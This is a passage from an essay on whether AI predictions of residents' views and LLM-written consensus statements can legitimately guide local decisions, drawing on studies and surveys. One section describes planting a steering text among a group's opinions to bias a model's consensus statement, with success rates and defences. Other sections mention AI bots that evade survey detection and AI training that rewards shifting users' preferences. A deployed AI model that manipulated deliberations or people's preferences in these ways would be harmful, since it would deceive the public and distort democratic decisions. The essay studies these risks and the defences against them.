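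Five replies are too few to estimate how many comments were false. CiviClick says it contacted more than half a million people, so many senders may have been real. It is also unclear how the campaign used AI. A federal prosecutor had separately threatened to take the agency to court if it adopted penalties on gas appliances. Still, the vote was so close that the comments could have changed the outcome even if they had only a small effect on board members.

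Researchers disagree about how vulnerable surveys are to manipulation by AI. Sean Westwood of Dartmouth found that language models can pass as human respondents, evade current detection methods and push results in a chosen direction (reported in Euronews, 2025). Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, answer that completing one survey is much easier than joining a managed panel, where a company tracks each member's identity and behaviour over time. One of them works for such a company and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound. However, a survey that a council posts as an open link has none of a panel's protections.

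The council could instead choose residents at random from the electoral register and post each a single-use code. Fake residents would have no code, although real ones could still let an AI answer for them. Open consultations are harder to protect, since identity checks can discourage genuine participants. Officials can reduce the incentive to cheat by reading comments for their arguments and using a random sample to measure support.

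California has also changed its law. The text approved on 30 September 2026 (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026) excludes AI systems from the people entitled to take part under the state's open-government laws. It also forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to pretend that a real person has contacted an agency. Residents may still use AI for their own comments if they do not send many more than a person ordinarily would. A campaign that persuaded 20,000 real people to send one AI-written letter each would probably remain legal. Agencies can enforce the ban on impersonation only if they notice the false comments.

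When a language model writes a group's statement, an attacker may be able to steer it with a single text. Gudiño-Rosero tested this with opinions from the Habermas Machine experiments, replacing one person's opinion in each group with text designed to steer the model. Groups without a clear majority were the most vulnerable. Text promoting the policy made the statement supportive 79% of the time when the original was ambiguous, and 58% of the time when the original opposed the policy. Nearly all the models were easier to push towards the positions of right-wing unionist parties than towards those of left-wing parties that favour independence.

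In tests on one small model, a set of defences reduced the share of altered results from 57.9% to 20.2%. A filter flagged over 99% of the planted texts and no genuine opinions, but on its own it lowered the share only to 47.7%. Training the model to count the opinions on each side before writing produced the largest improvement. The full set of defences also changed the position of about 15% of statements when there was no attack. Stronger models may do better, but attackers can study any published filter and write texts to get past it.

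The council can limit the damage by counting positions with ordinary software and letting residents vote on the final statement. It could also have the model write statements for small groups first. A planted text would then affect only one group at first, but residents would have more to read.

### The people who run the system

Operators can change the result through their choice of settings, without using fake residents. Suppose 60% of the town's adults live in outer districts, where 35% support the charge, and 40% live near the centre, where 65% do. Support across the town is 47%. An operator who takes 60% of the sample from the centre and does not correct for this will report 53%. The table adds examples from earlier sections, including Pew Research Center's comparison of two models.

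| Operator's choice | One setting | Another setting |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in the sample | 60% from outer districts: 47% support the charge | 60% from the centre: 53% support it |
| Which options the survey lists | No charge, £3 and £8: £3 wins on Borda points | No charge and £3: no charge wins |
| Which goals count | Traffic and fairness: the high charge wins | Traffic, fairness and trade: the lower charge with discounts wins |
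| Which model predicts opinion | Claude Opus 4.6: 70% dissatisfied with the country | GPT-5.1: 100% dissatisfied |

Four choices with two settings each allow 16 versions of the system. An operator could run all 16 in private and publish the most convenient result without falsifying any data. To prevent this, the council could announce its settings before collecting any data, as Anthis and colleagues did with the hypotheses for their experiment on people. It could also publish the result of every reasonable version, though someone would have to decide which versions are reasonable.

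Open code would let outsiders repeat the calculation and try other settings. They still could not check whether the respondents were real, and attackers could learn how the filters work. An independent auditor could inspect the filters in confidence, submit test data and compare the system's predictions with a fresh survey. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (Altman, 2026) recommends such audits and AI platforms run in the public interest. But an auditor who depends on the operator for future work has a reason to be lenient, and the findings may no longer hold once a supplier updates its model.

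Another check is to compare the system's predictions with those of a rival company's system. Models can err on different questions, as the two in Pew's comparison did, so a large gap between two predictions is a sign that at least one is wrong. Agreement is less informative, since both models may have learned the same mistake from similar data. The council would have to commit to asking residents when the systems disagree, or it could pick the answer it preferred.

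Few companies can supply the strongest models. This makes it harder to set up rival systems and gives suppliers some of the power over public debate that worries Tallent. A supplier could change how its model weighs residents' arguments without the council noticing. Gudiño-Rosero recommends that citizens control the models, code and data behind their digital twins, and suggests that twins of political parties should run on open, state-controlled models. State control would reduce dependence on companies, but it would give more power to the government, whose policies residents may want to oppose.

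That power is most dangerous under an authoritarian government. A set of twins covering all 40,000 adults would give it a list of probable opponents, including people who had never criticised anyone in public. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, points out that East Germany's secret police needed about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants to watch 16 million people. AI could do much of that work at a fraction of the cost. Rules against misuse offer limited protection, because a government that controls parliament and the courts can change or ignore them.

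Collecting less data is safer. The council could keep totals and delete individual predictions, so that a later government would find nothing to misuse. It could also model public figures instead of citizens. Gudiño-Rosero built agents for Swiss lawmakers from their public records and had the agents from each party deliberate. The agents' joint statements covered more of the differences within parties than official press releases did, though mainly for parties on the left and in the centre. Such a system would need no private data about voters, but it would reveal little about where voters disagree with their parties.

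### How policies change what people want

A system can influence its own future results even if everyone uses it honestly, because the policies it selects affect the preferences it measures next. For example, people may stop wanting something because they cannot have it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster calls preferences formed this way *adaptive preferences*.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 residents want an evening bus and the other 400 would rather save the money. Running the bus satisfies 60% of them, and cancelling it satisfies 40%. But two years after a cancellation, 350 of the 600 have got used to staying at home and prefer to save the money, so the cancellation satisfies 75%. If preferences would have stayed the same with the bus running, a system that judges policies by satisfaction two years later will cancel the bus.

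AI can change people's preferences without any designer intending it. Micah Carroll and colleagues argued in 2024 that common methods of training AI to satisfy people can reward it for changing what they want. They compared several ways to define success when preferences change and found that each risked either allowing unwanted influence or making the system too cautious.

The council could judge each policy by people's preferences both before and after it took effect. For the bus, it would report 40% and 75%, showing councillors that opinion had changed after the cancellation. They could not simply rely on the earlier figure, because some residents may have discovered that they did not need the bus. Elster suggests that preferences people change through learning tend to last, while adaptive ones tend to reverse when the lost option returns. If the council restored the bus for three months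 and the 350 wanted it again, they had probably adapted to losing it. The trial would cost money, though, and a few months may be too short to undo a habit.

Information from the system can also change preferences. In the experiment with 746 people, participants' own budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part directly and 13.9 when an agent represented them. The experiment had no group that answered the same questions twice without taking part, so some of this change may be ordinary inconsistency. But if much of it came from the discussion, whoever chooses the agents' model and instructions can influence what residents want as well as how the system records it.

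The council could measure such effects by randomly choosing some residents to receive no messages from the system and surveying them separately. If their views came to differ from everyone else's, the system would be the likely cause. This would not work for the effects of the road charge itself, which nobody in the town can avoid.

### Whether citizens can still object

People who rely on the system may also become less able to challenge it. Gudiño-Rosero warns of "political deskilling", in which citizens who trust their twins stop trying to understand what they are voting for. The twins' mistakes then become harder to find. If a twin votes on 300 questions a year and gets a quarter wrong, it makes 75 mistakes, and a resident who checks 12 of the votes will find about three.

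This is a prediction, and AI can also improve political knowledge. Page cites an experiment with around 3,000 people in which those who used AI to investigate political questions became better at telling true information from false, with gains similar to those from ordinary internet searches. But these participants were looking for answers themselves, and a resident whose twin votes automatically has less reason to do so.

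Effective opposition also depends on organisation. Residents who collect signatures against a road charge meet other opponents, learn how the council works and can keep watching it after the vote. Altman worries that AI will weaken civil society by reducing the money and time that campaigns take. If agents can gather objections overnight, residents may win one dispute without forming a group that can take on the next. But easier campaigns also help people who never had the time or money to organise, and nobody yet knows which effect will be larger.

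A right of appeal gives residents a reason to stay involved, but it has to cover more than individual votes. A woman who proves that her twin misrepresented her can correct one vote in 40,000, which will almost never change the result. Residents also need to be able to challenge the sample, the goals or the model, and to see enough of how the system works to do so. The council could also agree to hold a referendum whenever a set number of residents petition for one. Petitions would protect isolated people less well than those with energetic neighbours, and organisers would have to check for fake signatures.

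An expiry date takes effect even if nobody complains. The road charge could lapse after three years unless residents renewed it in a real vote, so it would not stay in force indefinitely because of an old prediction. This is practical for a few major policies. But if a system made several hundred decisions a year, residents would face several hundred renewal votes a year after the first three years, and they would probably ask their twins to handle them.

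## Whether a correct prediction gives authority to govern

So far, a council could refuse to govern by the system's predictions simply because some of them are wrong. Suppose instead that the system correctly predicts how each of the town's 40,000 adults would vote on a £3 charge for drivers. The ballot offers only yes and no, so the choice of aggregation rule makes little difference either. If 55% would vote yes, may the council start charging drivers without holding the vote?

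### Why the prediction might be enough

If the prediction is correct, the result would be the same with or without a vote, so anyone who wants the vote has to explain what it adds. Lechterman argues in *The Perfect Politician* that people who value democracy only for its results cannot explain this, because their view would give them a moral duty to hand power to a machine if it reliably governed better than elected politicians.

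Without the system or a vote, councillors would decide, and they too must guess what residents want, because ballots carry so little information. American evidence suggests that politicians often guess badly. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron found in 2018 that state politicians of both parties thought their voters were more conservative than they were. In 2014, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 proposed policy changes with opinion polls. Once they accounted for the preferences of wealthy people and interest groups, average citizens' preferences had almost no separate effect on what the government did. Critics replied that middle-income and wealthy Americans agreed on about nine in ten of those proposals, so average citizens often got what they wanted.

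Predictions would also cover people who do not vote. Suppose residents reject the charge in a referendum by 9,000 votes to 7,000. Of the 24,000 who stay at home, 15,000 would have voted yes and 9,000 no. The town has no charge, although 22,000 of its 40,000 adults support one. Poorer people are often among those who stay at home, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) suggests that giving everyone an AI proxy could make their say more equal. Denmark's Synthetic Party, whose figurehead is a chatbot called Leader Lars, claims to speak for non-voters, according to *Synthetic political actors*.

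### A prediction is not a decision

A shop that knows for certain that a customer would buy a coat still cannot charge her card for it. Buying, promising and voting change what people owe one another, but forecasting these acts does not. On this view, the council does not have residents' permission even though it knows they would give it. Rousseau's claim that no one can will on another's behalf leads to the same conclusion.

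A voter can also change her mind until she casts her ballot, and hearing a forecast may change it. Revel and Pénigaud begin their article with a line from Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground*: "Who wants to want according to a little table?" A resident who felt the same way might vote against whatever the system predicted for her, and then no prediction she heard could be correct.

Publishing the town's predicted total can also change how people vote. Suppose 45% of residents will vote yes whatever happens, 45% will vote no, and 10% will join whichever side the forecast puts ahead. Forecasts of 55% and 45% in favour would both come true, so whoever chose which one to publish would be choosing the policy. The system could instead predict how people would vote if they heard no forecast, but publishing that prediction might change some of their votes.

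Defenders of digital twins can answer that people often bind themselves in advance, for example by giving a relative power of attorney. If a resident has switched on her twin and can overrule it before every vote, it acts with her permission. This is a good answer, but only for residents who sign up. A system limited to volunteers would lose most non-voters, and including them was one of the main reasons for using predictions.

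In medicine, predicted wishes might count without permission. Some ethicists propose training a language model on information about a patient so that it can predict her treatment choices if she becomes unable to speak. Annoni objects that respecting someone's autonomy means more than satisfying her preferences, while McFarland (2025) argues that the two need not conflict. Whoever is right, doctors would consult the model because the patient cannot answer, whereas nearly all of the town's residents can.

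### Reasons that nobody can inspect

In *The threat of algocracy*, Danaher (2016) uses *algocracy* for a situation in which algorithms limit people's opportunities to take part in and understand public decisions. Many critics worry about secrecy, which a government could end by publishing its code. Danaher considers opacity, where people could not follow a calculation even if they could see all of it, at least as serious.

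Danaher applies David Estlund's case against rule by the wise to machines. Estlund accepts that some people may know better than others how to govern, but denies that this gives them authority, because others can reasonably refuse to accept them as the experts. People could resist algocracy by restricting the use of algorithms in government, but they would lose the better decisions that the algorithms might make. They could also try to accommodate it, for instance by enhancing human abilities to help people keep up. Danaher doubts that either approach would succeed without risking other things people value about making decisions together.

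Revel and Pénigaud add that consent requires rules that everyone understands and knows the others understand. They also want somebody to be answerable for the result. A language model can write a plausible justification for almost any output, but it is not committed to the reasons it gives and faces no consequences if they turn out to be false.

One answer to these objections is that voters do not give reasons either. If 22,000 people vote for the charge in secret, nobody can ask them why, and some of their reasons may be terrible. The losers accept the result because they can check the count. The council could also let residents check a prediction, by asking a random sample how they would vote. If the system forecasts 60% support, 400 answers are enough, because the margin of error is about 5 percentage points.

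A close result is much harder to check. To confirm a forecast of 50.4% with the usual 95% confidence, the council would have to ask about 24,000 of the 40,000 adults, which would save little effort compared with holding the referendum.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies to Danaher differently, arguing that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. He doubts that the usual standards apply to algorithms, because they do not seem to have such duties. He may be right about the algorithm, but the council still has duties to residents. A driver who wants to know why she must pay £3 can demand an answer from the councillors who installed the system, even if the software owes her none.

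People also need to be able to resist a decision. Seth Lazar's lecture *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) observes that laws have to be public to work, because nobody can follow a rule they do not know. Publicity also lets people criticise a law or openly disobey it. Algorithms that prevent conduct do not have to be public to work. A driver who objects to the charge can enter the centre, refuse to pay and defend herself in court. She could not do this if the system stopped her car at the boundary. This is an argument for cameras and bills over automatic barriers, however the council reaches its decision.

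### Ruling together

*Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) identifies six values that democratic institutions serve. The table applies them to a perfect prediction that takes effect without a vote.

| Value | What democratic politics offers | What happens under the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | An equal say in decisions | Every preference counts equally, but nobody exercises a say |
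| Authorisation | Control over those who hold power | Residents have not approved this use of power |
| Participation | Practice in public life | Residents have nothing to do |
| Conciliation | A procedure that losers can accept as fair | Losers have to trust the prediction |
| Transformation | A chance to change one's views by meeting opponents | Residents have less reason to meet them |
| Collective intelligence | Debate that combines scattered knowledge and produces new ideas | The system works with the views people already hold |

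Lazar and Manuali emphasize conciliation. People who have watched a majority outvote them have a reason to accept the result, though a weaker one if they belong to a minority that always loses. When a language model produces the decision, the losers cannot inspect or repeat its steps. This objection is more convincing against a model that writes a consensus statement than against digital twins whose votes the council counts publicly. Losers could check that count and would have to take only the individual votes on trust.

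Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* develops the argument about participation by distinguishing systems that aggregate preferences from institutions that form citizens. In ancient Athens, about 30,000 men could attend an assembly that met some forty times a year, and most of them spent a year on the council that set its agenda. A few administrators could have made decisions faster. Alexis de Tocqueville similarly defended juries in the 1830s because serving on one taught people to take responsibility, although he thought judges were quicker and made fewer legal errors. No prediction, however accurate, can give a resident that experience.

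However, most people take no part in most public decisions now. Someone who votes every four years gets little practice in governing, and she would lose nothing if the system decided where to put a bus stop. AI Frontiers similarly notes that citizens already leave most decisions to institutions whose work they never see. This is a good defence of using predictions for minor questions, but it does not justify delegating every decision, because residents who never decided anything together would get no practice at all. The argument about participation therefore limits how many decisions a town can delegate, but it does not identify which ones.

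Lechterman doubts that equality alone rules out government by machine. A king is a social superior to his subjects, but a machine does not live among people or expect privileges from them. This argument holds only if the machine's owners do not become social superiors themselves. He takes more seriously the idea that people would feel alienated from laws they had not made, though he is unsure how much that matters, since many might accept it in return for less injustice. The 22,000 supporters of the charge would at least recognise the policy as one they wanted, though they could not regard it as something they had achieved.

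### Claims to speak for the whole people

Revel and Pénigaud worry more about a government that claims to match the people's will perfectly than about one that fails to match it. If a government embodies what the people want, its opponents appear to be resisting a will they are supposed to share, and it can silence them in their own name. For this reason, the political theorist Bernard Manin valued the gap that representative government keeps between rulers and ruled, which lets a resident deny a councillor's claim to speak for the town. If the general will is indeterminate, no prediction could close that gap, but a government with a trusted machine might persuade people that it had done so.

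An honestly reported prediction would make such a claim harder to defend, because it would show that 18,000 residents oppose the charge. It could also show that a mayor was wrong to claim public support. If opponents persuaded 2,001 supporters to change sides, a perfect system would register the new majority at once, while the losers of an election may wait years for the next one.

Opponents need more than an accurate count of their supporters. Elections also give them seats, a public platform and a date by which to prepare an alternative. If predictions replaced council elections, opponents could still argue, but residents would have no occasion to compare them with the people in power and choose between them. This objection is much weaker if the system sets only the road charge and the elections continue.

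### Using predictions as evidence

A council can take a prediction into account without being bound by it. Lim and Savulescu (2026), in *AI preference prediction and policy making*, distinguish using AI as an *epistemic tool*, which gives policymakers evidence, from using it as part of the *procedure* that makes the decision. Councillors who treat the predicted 55% support for the charge as evidence weigh it together with the traffic forecast and the effects on disabled drivers, whereas if the prediction is the procedure, the charge passes because 55% is a majority.

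Lim and Savulescu also separate predictions about groups from predictions about individuals, and predicted preferences from inferred values. The council learns less from knowing that a resident would vote no than from knowing that she worries about low-paid shift workers. Her worry might lead it to exempt night-time journeys. Policymakers could use such information to look for objections to a plan, check their beliefs about what the public will accept, and justify their proposals.

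Evidence of public preferences can be overruled, which matters when a majority wants something unjust. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* argues that public preferences should help to settle questions on which reasonable ethical theories disagree, but that even very widespread preferences should not decide questions on which the theories firmly agree. If most residents wanted to charge wheelchair users double, neither a perfect prediction of that preference nor a referendum would give councillors a reason to do it, so the limit applies to majorities in general.

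If a prediction is accurate enough, decision makers may treat it as binding rather than as evidence to weigh. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* raises the concern that, if the medical predictor works as well as its designers hope, doctors and relatives may feel morally or legally obliged to follow it, even when they think something else would be better for the patient. Councillors would face similar pressure, because voting against a perfect forecast would mean openly defying most residents. They could still do so if they gave reasons, and residents could remove them at the next election. Requiring councillors to explain any departure from the forecast leaves the decision with the council, provided that they sometimes do depart from it.

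### Drafts for residents to ratify

Under another compromise, the machine drafts a policy and residents vote on it, much as Rousseau's lawgiver proposes laws that only the people can enact. The vote answers the objection that nobody has willed the policy. Revel and Pénigaud likewise hold that an AI summary of opinion gains its standing from people who are free to endorse or reject it.

Whoever writes the draft keeps considerable power, however, as Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed in 1978. Suppose the town has no charge, each resident prefers charges closer to her own ideal, and the middle resident's ideal is £3. She is equally unhappy with no charge and with £6, so she will vote for £5.50 if the only alternative is no charge. Everyone who wants a higher charge than she does will also vote for it, so it passes, though a majority would have preferred £3. Lazar and Manuali raise the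 same problem with lists of AI-written statements, since people who approve one list might have preferred another. Letting residents amend the draft, or choose among several, would reduce the drafter's power.

Ratification also takes time. If the system produced 300 drafts a year and each took ten minutes to read, every resident would need 50 hours to read them all. AI Frontiers describes hypothetical ballots with hundreds of items and AI that helps people get through them, but residents who approve drafts because an assistant recommends them would again be relying on a prediction.

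The council could instead send each draft to a different panel of 101 residents, chosen by lot and paid for their time. For 300 drafts it would need 30,300 places a year, or about three for every four adults, so most people would serve every year or two. A panel this size would reject a charge with 55% support about one time in six, so major decisions would need larger panels or a full referendum. Every draft that passed would have been approved by residents with time to read it, though most residents would not have voted on it.

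Elected politicians could ratify AI drafts on everyone's behalf, though citizens may not know when they do. A study covered in Euronews' *Politicians are letting AI write speeches and laws without telling voters* (2026) found this kind of undisclosed AI use. Whoever ratifies the drafts, the council could test whether they read them by occasionally including one with an obvious fault, such as a £300 charge that should be £3. If they approved it, the council would know that the vote had become a formality.

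### What people say they would accept

Surveys and experiments measure *perceived legitimacy*, or whether people believe a decision-maker has the right to decide. The legal scholar Richard Fallon, quoted in *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), describes legitimacy in this sense as citizens' belief in a claim to authority, "whether warranted or not". *Actual legitimacy* is whether the decision-maker has that right. A council might persuade people to pay a charge it has no right to impose, or fail to persuade them when it does have the right.

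Polls often find high support for replacing politicians with AI. Lechterman cites a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain, in which 51% of Europeans favoured replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was over 75% in China, 40% in the United States and 31% in Britain. In spring 2026, the Russian recruitment company SuperJob asked 1,600 economically active Russians about giving an AI some seats in the Duma, the lower house of parliament, where it would analyse voter data to defend voters' interests. CNews' *Каждый второй россиянин готов заменить госслужащих на ИИ* (2026) reports that 54% were in favour, including 62% of men and 46% of women. Some supporters said AI would at least be honest. One opponent asked how it would learn people's interests without talking to them, and said that using their digital traces would be surveillance.

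These answers do not amount to approval of binding predictions. Both surveys asked about replacing only some politicians, and SuperJob's question described an AI that already served citizens. Respondents may also have been expressing a low opinion of their current politicians. In *Population preferences for AI system features across eight different decision-making contexts*, respondents wanted a human to have the final word on important decisions that affect people directly. Hale (2026), in *Citizens want the benefits of AI, but they also want to know*, reports research finding that the public wants to know more about how governments use AI.

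Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, tested reactions to the use of AI in deciding the European Union's annual budget. In April 2019, 572 people from a German online panel read about the budget and saw the same chart of how the money was divided. The researchers randomly assigned each person to read that politicians decided alone, that an AI system decided alone, or that the AI made proposals for politicians to pass. Participants answered questions on five-point scales. The table compares the two arrangements involving AI with politicians deciding alone.

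| Question | AI proposes, politicians decide | AI decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Could citizens influence the decision? | 0.26 points lower | 0.49 points lower |
| Was the process fair and appropriate? | No clear difference | 0.35 points lower |
| Would the budget achieve its goals? | No clear difference | 0.22 points lower |
| Do you accept the decision? | No clear difference | 0.35 points lower |

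The budget never changed, so the lower scores in the last two rows show that people judged the same result differently depending on who made it. The experiment also shows that good results would not automatically bring acceptance. However, the effects were modest, the panel was more educated than the German public, and opinions of AI may have changed a great deal since 2019.

In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) studied *losers' consent*, or whether people accept decisions that go against them. They recruited 181 Americans to vote on three proposals, including a $30 minimum wage. An AI first interviewed about half of them, chosen at random, for 45 minutes. About half of each group then explored other people's predicted support and recorded interviews on a display like Agora's. At the end, everyone learned that the decision had gone against them.

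Among people who had not given an interview, those who saw the display trusted the decision more, by 0.71 standard deviations, a large effect. They were also somewhat more willing to comply, by 0.34 standard deviations, though that estimate is less certain. Among people who had given an interview, the display raised trust by only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants felt more invested and so reacted more strongly to losing. This is a discouraging sign for a town that plans to interview the residents it represents. The experiment also had no real consequences, and people might be less accepting of a charge they had to pay.

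*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) holds that a system's authority rests on the beliefs of the people it governs, who will see even accurate decisions as arbitrary if they cannot understand the reasons. Fulay and colleagues' results show why such beliefs are a poor test of whether authority is deserved. The researchers made every participant lose by fixing each result in advance and picking profiles that made the crowd appear to support it. One participant correctly suspected that the percentages were not real, but felt reassured after hearing their own genuine recording in the display.
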